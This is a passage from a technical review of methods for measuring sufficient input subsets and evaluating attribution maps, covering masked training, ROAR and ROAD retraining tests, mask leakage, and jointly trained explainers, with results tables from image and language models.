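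Training with gaps doesn't always remove the bias. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and retrained Llama 3.1 on text masked this way. Its answers still shifted by 0.170 and 0.152 on their bias measure for the two question sets, far more than the retrained image models' answers did.

### When training with gaps makes subsets smaller

Vafa and colleagues measured the effect on size directly and found the opposite of Feng and colleagues' result. They look for the smallest part of a text that leads a language model to predict the same next word as the full text. Their search starts with only the last word and repeatedly adds the word that most increases the probability of this target word, until the target becomes the top prediction. Removed words are left out of the computation, and the kept words retain their positions, as in attention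 masking.

In one example, GPT-2 predicts "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty. The search finds that "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" are enough.

The researchers continued training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a mixture of complete and partial texts. To make each partial text, they first chose the number of words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picked the words at random. Keeping each word with a probability of one half would almost never have produced a short context, because 99% of the samples from 1,024 tokens would contain between 464 and 560 tokens.

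On short passages with a predictable final word, the average subset fell from 13.1 tokens with the standard model to 7.1 with the retrained one. The model, search and removal rule were otherwise the same, so the difference comes from the training. But some of the difference may arise because the search came closer to the true minimum with the retrained model, rather than because the minimum itself was smaller. On 40 passages where the researchers could find the true minimum for the retrained model, the search's subsets were about 1.2 times that size. They couldn't find the true minimum for the standard model, and the search may have missed it by more.

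The number of possible answers may explain why training with gaps can make subsets either larger or smaller. SNLI has three answers, so an erratic response to a fragment often favours the right one, and training that makes the model less confident on fragments increases the number of words needed. GPT-2 chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so an erratic response almost never favours the right one, and better handling of gaps makes it easier to get the right word from a small subset. The training goals also differed, since Feng and colleagues trained their models to give low-confidence predictions on fragments, while Vafa and colleagues trained theirs to predict the right word from them.

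### Sufficient subsets in larger language models

Measurements on newer models use deletion or attention masking, and they differ in what has to stay the same.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, deleted tokens from ordinary prompts only if Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, still produced exactly the same continuation without them. The prompts averaged 39 tokens, and they could delete about 61% of these. The continuations averaged about eight tokens, so this test is stricter than preserving one word.

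Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how many of the most recent tokens LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B need to predict the next one. They hid the earlier text by attention masking, and required the model to give the correct token a probability at least 0.2 higher than its second choice. In texts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

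The 96 tokens are only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient subset, because some of them may be unnecessary. The researchers never tried fewer than 32 tokens, so they couldn't have found a two-word subset. They also included only predictions that the models got right with confidence on the full text. When they required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to stay close to those for the full text, the models needed more context, and some predictions needed nearly the whole text.

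Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a prompt containing worked examples that show a model how to turn programming instructions into logical formulas. Their program splits the prompt into pieces, deletes a piece if the output stays the same without it, and tries smaller pieces when it can't delete any more. The model had to produce the original formulas for two new inputs, and again in a repeat test. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the program removed an average of 65.3% of the prompt's 1,749 characters.

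The largest models tolerated the most deletion, and Llama-3.3-70B tolerated 87.3% in one setting. But size isn't the only factor, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model tolerated only about 44% on average, less than a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. All these figures come from a single prompt.

| Work | Removal rule | What must stay the same | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues, standard GPT-2 | attention masking | next word | 13.1 tokens |
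| Vafa and colleagues, GPT-2 trained with gaps | attention masking | next word | 7.1 tokens |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | deletion | whole continuation | about 15 of 39 tokens |
| Vakilian and colleagues | attention masking of earlier text | next word, with a clear lead | at most 96 tokens in 75–80% of cases |
| Alfageeh and colleagues | deletion | formulas for two inputs | about 35% of the characters |

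*FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that most models keep their performance on four tasks after losing 20% of the prompt. But performance is averaged over many inputs, so individual answers may change even when the average stays the same.

None of these studies applies two removal rules to the same model and texts, so the effect of the rule on subset size in large language models has not been measured. Rakotonirina and colleagues' search would be a good place to start measuring it, because Pythia's weights are public and the same program could hide tokens from attention instead of deleting them.

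## Retraining new models on masked data: the ROAR test

Counterfactual Training trains one network on images with random gaps. ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain, trains new networks for each way of choosing the gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to compare attribution methods. ROAR measures how much of an image a network needs once it has learned from incomplete images, but it doesn't give the size of a sufficient subset for any single image.

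### The procedure

To test integrated gradients at a removal rate of 30%, for example, the researchers do the following:

1. Train a network on complete images.
2. Use integrated gradients to score every pixel of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the 30% of pixels with the highest scores with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on the masked training images, from random starting weights, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
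5. Repeat step 4 until there are five new networks, and average their accuracy.

Low accuracy is a good result for the attribution method because it suggests that the method found the useful pixels. The controls are two rankings that do not depend on the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels at five removal rates, and also ran a reversed test that keeps the top-scoring pixels. This produced 540 masked datasets and required 2,700 training runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* rates ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of an explanation, but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use.

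### The same masks with and without retraining

The random control gives the most important result for subset sizes. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images masked the same way reached 63.5%.

| Pixels replaced at random | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
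| none | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 72.7% | 80.7% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 75.8% | 51.1% |
| 90% | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |

Retraining separates two causes of the original network's failure. The remaining pixels contain enough information for 63.5% accuracy, and a better network might exceed that. Lost information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network loses. The other 63 come from how that network responds to scattered pixels on a flat background.

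On ImageNet, removing the first 10% of pixels lowers accuracy by four points, while removing the next 80% lowers it by only nine more. Part of the early drop may not come from the missing pixels. The researchers prepared the training images as they would test images before masking them, so the new networks probably saw less random variation in training.

With the masks held fixed, retraining should never lower accuracy on masked images, because training could in principle produce the original network. If a share of pixels counts as sufficient when it allows a certain accuracy, retraining therefore reduces the measured size or leaves it unchanged, compared with using the same mean colour without retraining. Imperfect training can produce small exceptions. Carter and colleagues found that an ordinary VGG16 classified its selected 5% subsets with 93.3% accuracy, while networks trained on such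 subsets reached 92.6%.

The effect also depends on how much of the network is allowed to change. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, kept a random 10% of the pixels and compared three degrees of adaptation. Accuracy on the masked images was:

| What training can change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all weights, from a random start | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
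| all weights, from the original network | 56.0% | 42.2% | 33.9% |
| only the last layer of the original network | 32.9% | 19.1% | 15.3% |

If 60% accuracy were the requirement, a random tenth of the pixels would be sufficient in the first row but not in the others. The two lighter forms of training also used fewer images and fewer passes through them, so some of the gap comes from less training rather than from tighter limits on how much the model could change.

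### What the artificial data show

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data in which they knew the useful features. Each example has 16 features:

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. The numbers aᵢ and dᵢ are the same for all examples, while z, η and ε are random. Only four of the aᵢ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about z.

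The researchers then removed features according to the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that ROAR identifies the bad ranking and that the test without retraining does not.

But the original model may really have used some of the "uninformative" features. All 16 contain the noise η, and a linear model can use one feature to subtract the noise from another. A smaller example makes this visible. Let x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = η, and let the model compute

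x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2 = z

This model is always right. If we replace x₃ with its mean of zero, the model computes z + η/2 and is right only about 85% of the time, assuming that z and η follow the same normal distribution. A retrained model can use x₁ − x₂ instead and always be right. ROAR would class x₃ as unimportant, although the original model depends on it.

Retraining tests whether the masked data still contain enough information to predict the labels. It doesn't identify the features that the original model used. A fall in accuracy without retraining is also not always an artefact.

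### Why redundancy makes small subsets look sufficient

Suppose ten pixels all equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A network adds them up and multiplies the sum by 0.5, which gives a logit of 5 for the first class. If removed pixels count as zero and the confidence threshold is 0.9, which requires a logit of about 2.2, the network needs five of the ten pixels. A new network trained on images with only one of these pixels can reach the threshold by giving that pixel a larger weight. The measured size of the sufficient subset then falls from five to one, even though the original network doesn't reach the threshold with one pixel.

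Redundancy has the opposite effect when the aim is to destroy the information, because all ten pixels must be removed before a retrained network's accuracy falls. As the number of copies grows, a smaller share of them is sufficient, but a test must remove more pixels to detect their importance.

Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attributes it to the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. The redundancy is weaker when the classes differ in fine detail, which may be why Birdsnap networks lose over 40% of their accuracy when 90% of pixels are removed at random, while ImageNet networks lose only 17%.

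*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the result also depends on the coordinates that describe the image. If two identical pixels both reveal the class, removing either one changes nothing. But if we store the same image as the sum and difference of the two pixels, the sum contains all the information about the class, and removing that one number destroys that information.

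#### Two separate tenths that are both enough

The reversed version of ROAR, called Keep and Retrain, is closer to a test of sufficiency. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Hooker and colleagues' results for ImageNet allow a comparison between networks trained on the top tenth and networks trained on the bottom tenth:

| Ranking | Only the top 10% kept | Only the bottom 10% kept |
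|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Gradient | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 53.4% | 10.4% |

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

The top and bottom tenths of pixels ranked by integrated gradients don't overlap, yet a network trained on either comes within nine points of the accuracy on complete images. Both do better than a random tenth. High accuracy after retraining therefore can't be evidence that the original network relied on a particular tenth.

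Cai and colleagues' explanation is that integrated gradients gives negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so the lowest-ranked pixels contain strong evidence for other classes rather than useless background. A new network can learn to predict the class from this evidence. On MNIST, their new networks reached 99.0% accuracy with the top tenth of pixels, 97.0% with the bottom tenth and 78.6% with a random tenth. The positions of the kept pixels may also have helped, since a mask can itself reveal the class.

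Hooker and colleagues found that the version of the test that keeps the top pixels was poor at telling attribution methods apart, because most of them scored similarly. Cai and colleagues disagree, arguing that the removal version seemed to separate the methods better only because the comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which are never negative. In their own tests, which used only signed scores, keeping the top pixels separated the methods well and ranked integrated gradients first on all three datasets.

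### Recursive retraining for text

Redundancy also makes a poor ROAR result hard to interpret. If accuracy stays high, either the ranking missed the important features or other features contain the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A network may rely on "great" alone, but with that word masked, a retrained network can use "liked" and stay just as accurate.

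Their Recursive ROAR masks a tenth of the words, trains a new network, and uses that network to score the remaining words before masking the next tenth. The second network would now give "liked" a high score, so the test would mask it too. With a linear model's weights as the scores, Recursive ROAR recovered the ideal order of removal on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, while ordinary ROAR did not. On health records of patients with and without diabetes, gradient scores beat random masking only in the recursive version.

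After retraining, the high score for "liked" comes from a network trained on data with "great" masked, so it doesn't describe the original network's decision. Madsen and colleagues say that the test evaluates an architecture rather than a specific trained model.

Their SNLI experiments, which masked words only in the first of the two sentences, also include an extreme case of a small sufficient subset. RoBERTa still scored 71% after retraining with the entire first sentence masked, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. For many examples, a retrained network therefore needs only the second sentence.

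### The charge that ROAR tests a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they test are not the network that produced the scores. Their defence considers what can happen to accuracy:

- **It falls.** The removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original network as well, especially if accuracy falls further than with random removal.
- **It stays the same.** Either the original network had no use for the removed pixels, in which case the test works as intended, or the image contains the same information elsewhere. Testing several removal rates should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop once the last copy is gone.

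They also argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if a network has learned to treat it that way, so there is no neutral way to test the original network.

The second half of the defence is weaker than the first. Accuracy drops suddenly only if the ranking eventually removes all the copies, and no such drop occurred with integrated gradients on ImageNet, even with 90% of pixels removed. The defence also has little bearing on sufficiency, since it concerns pixels whose removal lowers accuracy. Even if a kept subset allows high accuracy after retraining, the original network may have ignored it.

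Carter and colleagues found that the subsets selected for one network mostly failed on other existing networks. But when the researchers trained new networks on subsets selected for a different architecture, accuracy was high for all six pairs of architectures. Many networks can therefore learn to use the information in these subsets, even if they don't learn to do so in ordinary training.

Retraining also narrows the selected pixels' advantage over random ones. For ResNet20, the selected 5% beat a random 5% by 82 percentage points without retraining and by 42 with it. About half of the original advantage comes from the first network's responses to sparse images, not from better information in the selected pixels. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a selected 10% and reached 71.4% accuracy. This is only about eight points above the 63.5% that Hooker and colleagues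 reached with a random 10%, though the two studies used different networks.

How much this objection matters depends on the architecture. When Jain and colleagues retrained their networks on images with missing patches, the ResNet-50 changed considerably but the vision transformer did not. They conclude that researchers can test the transformer directly, without retraining it, though this is less certain for very small subsets.

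Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, use a compromise that needs only one round of extra training. They fine-tune the network on random masks that don't depend on any attribution method. During the test, they remove random parts of the explanation or of the rest of the input, up to a fixed share of the input, so that the masks stay similar to those in training. They also show that, if the ranking of features is accurate, the scores form a series of steps whose lengths indicate the number of important features.

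That number is a kind of explanation size, but only for the fine-tuned network. Because the method limits how much it removes, it also never has to test the network on a small subset alone, which is the case that sufficient subsets are about. This is partly how it avoids unfamiliar inputs.

### Blurred maps get better scores

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that a ranking can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the network. The proof uses two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, as features. The label is x₁, so x₂ is useless for predicting it. An attribution method scores one feature 2 and the other 1, and the network determines which gets the 2. The test removes the feature with the higher score.

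| Scores for (x₁, x₂) | Feature removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | x₁ | 50% |
| (1, 2) | x₂ | 100% |
| both cases after processing: (3, 2.9) | x₁ | 50% |

The processing step adds the two scores, then assigns the sum to x₁ and a slightly smaller number to x₂. If the two original cases are equally common, the average accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, which ROAR counts as an improvement. But the processed scores are the same for every network, so they no longer contain information about any particular network.

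The example proves that this can happen, but not that it is common. The processing works only because it happens to favour the useful feature. If it wrote the larger number for x₂, accuracy would rise to 100% and the score would get worse.

In a test on real images, Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps, but not the photographs, before using the maps as rankings. They used either a Gaussian filter, which averages each pixel's score with those of its neighbours, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They compared blurred and unblurred maps on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine kinds of map and removal rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The Gaussian filter lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and max-pooling did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant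 meant to reduce the influence of the mask, the Gaussian filter improved the score in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76.

These counts include very small differences, and the comparisons are not independent. But the pattern also appears without added blur. Across the attribution methods, map smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal rate. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR result level with those of two methods that produce smooth maps.

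Song and colleagues rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that blurring a map can't add information about the network. But the blurred map could still be a better explanation. Removing noise from a photograph adds no information either, but it can make the subject easier to recognise. Averaging the scores in a noisy map may likewise put the pixels in a better order. So the 76 improvements alone don't prove that ROAR rates maps as better just because they are blurred.

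Researchers still use this test to compare new attribution methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the half of the pixels its method ranks highest cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than for any other method it tested. Without a measure of how smooth the maps are, we can't tell whether the method identified pixels that matter more or just removed pixels in larger clumps.

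### Scattered pixels and single blocks

Stronger evidence for a bias towards compact masks comes from two rankings that don't depend on the network. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from the CUB-200 photographs, and retrained a ResNet50 each time. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Area removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one block |
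|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing 10% of the pixels as a block lowers accuracy nearly as much as removing 90% as scattered pixels. A researcher who removed scattered pixels would conclude that a tenth of the photograph is enough for most of the original accuracy, while one who removed blocks would conclude that even half is far from enough. Removing a block also lowers accuracy more than the random control does, which is the test attribution methods are supposed to pass, although the choice of block uses no information about any network. This weakens Hooker and colleagues' argument that a larger fall than with random removal suggests the original network used the removed pixels.

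The order can be reversed for ordinary convolutional networks that haven't been retrained. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, scattered black patches did more damage than clustered ones. A retrained network learns to ignore the edges of the gaps and can use the surviving pixels as a coarse sample of the whole picture. Scattered removal can therefore make sufficient subsets look large for the original network but small after retraining.

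The CUB-200 comparison changes the location of the kept pixels as well as their pattern. In an image 224 pixels wide, a centred square that covers 90% of the area leaves a frame about six pixels wide, which will rarely include much of the bird. Hooker and colleagues' keeping experiment provides a partial check, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to select whole objects. Applying each to three basic attribution methods gave six rankings. On ImageNet, networks trained on the top tenth of pixels in these rankings averaged 62.6% accuracy, about the same as the 63.6% for a random tenth. On Birdsnap, they averaged 53.1%, compared with 37.2% for a random tenth. Compact regions that lie on the bird can therefore be much better than scattered pixels for recognising it, so much of the block's damage on CUB-200 probably comes from covering the bird.

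## Masks whose shape reveals the class

ROAR's new networks can learn from both the values of the remaining pixels and the pattern of the gaps in a masked image. If the pattern differs between classes, a network can classify the images by their gaps and ignore the values. This effect, called mask leakage, makes a few pixels look sufficient although the information comes from the choice of pixels.

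### One bit in the choice of pixels

In a simple example, images have three pixels and belong to one of two equally common classes, A and B. Pixels 1 and 2 are white in every image, while pixel 3 is red in class A and blue in class B. An explainer (the procedure that selects the pixels) has access to the whole image. It keeps pixel 1 for class A and pixel 2 for class B, and paints the rest black. A new network trained on the results receives white-black-black for A and black-white-black for B, so it can classify every image correctly. One pixel therefore appears to be sufficient, although the kept pixel is always white and only its position reveals the class.

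Learning the class of one of these images is worth one bit, the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Write I(C; X) for the number of bits that X reveals about the class C, and I(C; X | Y) for the number it adds for someone who already knows Y. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use these quantities to separate the mask's contribution from that of the values. Let M be the mask and x′ the filled-in image that the network receives. Together they reveal the same amount about the class whichever one we look at first:

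I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

Rearranging gives the decomposition:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The information a filled-in image carries about the class limits how accurate a retrained network can be. It equals the feature information plus the mask information, minus a term called the mitigator. Feature information is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled-in image. If the gaps are plainly visible, the image already shows the mask, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

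For the three-pixel images, the terms in bits are:

| What the explainer keeps | Fill | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 for A, pixel 2 for B | black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pixel 1 for A, pixel 2 for B | white | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always pixel 3 | black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pixels 1 and 3 for A, pixels 2 and 3 for B | black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

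With a white fill, every image becomes completely white whichever pixel the explainer kept, so the one bit of information in the mask doesn't reach the network.

In the last row, pixel 3 is kept and its colour determines the class, yet the feature information is zero because the mask has already revealed the class. High mask information therefore doesn't prove that the kept values are useless.

### A network that sees only masks

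Rong and colleagues measured how much mask shape reveals about the class on CIFAR-10. They computed masks with eight attribution methods, built from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals). Then they trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. Accuracy reached almost 80% with the best masks, which came from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, compared with about 85% on complete images.

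They also tested whether a network can recover the mask from the filled-in image. A small network with three convolutional layers classified each pixel as original or filled in. When the fill was the mean colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must be close to zero.

The experiment by Rong and colleagues shows that high accuracy after retraining can't be attributed to the pixel values without a control. Their conclusion that the values play no important role in this kind of evaluation is too strong, because the values could contain the same information as the mask, as in the last row of the table. Accuracy is also only a rough measure of information. With two equally common classes, a best possible accuracy of 80% can correspond to anywhere from 0.28 to 0.60 bits of information about the class.

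A mask can reveal the class in at least two ways. The highest-ranked pixels may trace the outline of the object, or the ranking may reflect the explained network's decision in some less visible way. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Leakage raises accuracy, so it improves an attribution method's score when a test keeps the top-ranked pixels and worsens it when a test removes them. With the mean colour as the fill, the smoothed version of integrated gradients scored best of four variants when the test removed the least relevant pixels first, and worst when it removed the most relevant first. A sufficient subset consists of kept pixels, so for a retrained network, leakage makes the measured size smaller than it would be under a fill that hides the mask.

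### Hiding the mask by interpolation

Rong and colleagues propose a fill that makes the gaps harder to see, called noisy linear imputation. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones because they are closer. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the removed pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each one's equation includes the other's value, so the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. The program then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages.

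This fill uses only the kept pixels, so unlike a blur of the original photograph, it can't bring back content that was present only in the removed ones.

The researchers ranked the eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first, and compared the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With retraining, the correlation rose from −0.01 with the mean colour to 0.61 with interpolation. Without retraining, it rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

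Interpolation also raised the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the retraining. The resulting test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), took 33 seconds for integrated gradients, while ROAR took 65 minutes on the same hardware.

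Interpolation doesn't hide the mask perfectly, although the small network that detects filled-in pixels does much worse on interpolated images. A generative model hides the mask better, but it can add patterns that were not in the photograph, such as new markings on a dog, and it produces artefacts when 90% of the pixels are missing. On Food-101, interpolation made the rankings from the two removal orders agree more when the model was retrained but slightly less when it wasn't, and rankings that agree can still both be wrong.

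Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that ROAD still tests the network on altered images, and that ROAR avoids this only by changing the network. For their benchmark, they train a network to react to a planted pattern, so they know which pixels an explanation should find. They can know this only for networks with such a pattern.

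Researchers have started to take the leak into account. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* acknowledges that mask shapes can distort insertion and deletion scores and, as a check, reports ROAD results obtained with a "fixed imputer". If this means a fixed fill value, the check has the leak it is meant to reduce.

### Retrained and original networks respond differently

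A retrained network can learn any connection between masks and classes that appears in its training images. The original network never trained on those masks, so it can only use patterns that resemble something it has already learned, such as the outline of a pair of sunglasses. In the three-pixel example, suppose the original network uses only pixel 3. It receives black for both classes, so it is right half the time, while the retrained network is always right.

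Rong and colleagues' detailed results make it possible to compare the two cases with the same kept pixels. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies when only the top tenth according to smoothed integrated gradients remains:

| Fill | New networks | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| mean colour | 76.9% | 46.7% |
| noisy interpolation | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| generative model | 68.7% | 33.0% |

Changing from the mean colour to interpolation lowers the retrained networks' accuracy by four points and raises the original network's by ten. If we required 75% accuracy from the retrained networks, this tenth would be sufficient with the mean colour but not with interpolation. If we required 50% from the original network, it would be sufficient with interpolation but not with the mean colour. Interpolation therefore gives a larger measured size than the mean colour for the retrained networks and a smaller one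 for the original network.

The four points don't measure the leak alone, because interpolation also makes it harder for a new network to tell real pixels from interpolated ones, so it may use the real ones less well. The original network probably gains because an interpolated image looks more like a photograph than scattered pixels on a flat background do.

### New networks trained on selected pixels

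Mask leakage could also explain the high accuracy that Carter and colleagues reported for new networks trained on a selected 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images. They tried every combination of the network that chose the pixels and the architecture that learned from them. The last row gives each architecture's accuracy when trained and tested on complete images:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
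|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| none, complete images | – | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

A ResNet20 trained on only a twentieth of each image's pixels, chosen by a ResNet18, reaches 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% on complete images. A ResNet18 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet20 reaches 92.5%, down from its usual 95.2%. The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels.

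The selected pixels probably encode the prediction of the network that chose them. A ResNet18 classifies the complete image and keeps pixels that support its prediction, and the new network learns to recover that prediction from the selection. The results on corrupted images also fit this explanation. An ordinary ResNet20 classifies 69.4% of them correctly, but one trained on a ResNet18's selections reaches 75.1%, almost exactly the ResNet18's accuracy on those selections.

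Carter and colleagues instead take the success of every combination as evidence that the benchmark contains real patterns that don't depend on the model. But if the choice of features reveals the answer of the model that chose them, any reasonably flexible network should be able to learn that answer, so this success is expected under both explanations.

The researchers guarded against one form of leakage by selecting pixels for the class the chooser predicted, not the true class, so that the selection would not reveal the right answer on images the chooser got wrong. But the selection still depends on the prediction, which is right for more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images.

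Networks trained only on complete images mostly failed on another network's selected pixels, so the patterns are hard for a network to use without training on them. Networks trained on selected pixels also do poorly on complete photographs. With standard random crops and flips during training, their accuracy was between 10.9% and 14.3%, barely above chance, while networks trained on random pixels reached 21.0% to 37.1%. One possible explanation is that the networks trained on selected pixels learned a code that complete photographs don't contain. But Carter and colleagues point out that complete photographs are very unfamiliar to such networks, and without the crops and flips, a VGG16 did better on complete photographs after training on selected pixels than on random ones.

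Carter and colleagues report no control in which a network is given only the masks. If such a network reached 90% accuracy, the positions alone would account for most of the result. If its accuracy stayed near 10%, the result would have to depend on the kept values, though the chooser's prediction could still determine which values the new network receives.

Selection makes less difference on ImageNet. New Inception v3 networks reached 64.5% accuracy with a random 10% of the pixels and 71.4% with a selected 10%. When the right class only had to be among the network's five best guesses, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. That fits the inference about CIFAR-10, since a selection that reveals one predicted class would help with the first guess and do little for the other four. For ResNet50, selected pixels still led on the five-guess measure, but by 1.4 points, compared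 with ten on the first guess.

### Explainers that train together with a predictor

Some methods train the explainer together with the network that classifies its selections, so the two can learn a code in which the choice of features signals the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods in which a selector network chooses the features and a predictor network classifies the masked input. Training rewards both networks for correct predictions and penalises large selections.

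One such method, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. An image has 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can encode 784 values, and only ten are needed to identify the digit. The selector can recognise the digit from the complete image and choose a pixel reserved for that digit. The predictor then only needs to learn which pixel corresponds to which digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours masks whose shape reveals the class. If the complete input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The measured size then approaches one feature, however many the task requires. This may also explain why one of Bassan and colleagues' self-explaining networks selected only about five pixels on MNIST.

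A selection can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose a heart scan predicts a patient's risk if a blood test is abnormal, and a chest X-ray predicts it if the test is normal. The selector can give the predictor only the heart scan in the first case and only the X-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer the blood test result from which image it receives, so the explanation omits the test and is one feature too small.

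#### EVAL-X and REAL-X

ROAR can't detect such codes, because its new networks learn them too. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, instead uses an evaluator trained on random masks. Each feature stays with probability one half regardless of the image, so the masks contain no information about the class for the evaluator to learn. If training succeeds fully, the evaluator gives the true probability of each class given the visible values. The researchers then use it to classify the explainer's selections.

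REAL-X uses the same idea to build an explainer. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector looks for small selections that let this predictor get the class right. On MNIST, the accuracies were:

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE is an existing joint method. BASE-X is a joint method optimised in the same way as REAL-X, so the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X comes from how the predictor is trained.

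On artificial data with a feature that works like the blood test, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and the next best method had 2.29.

The predictor's task is harder when it has to handle arbitrary gaps in the input. On the artificial data, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with about 3% or less for INVASE and BASE-X.

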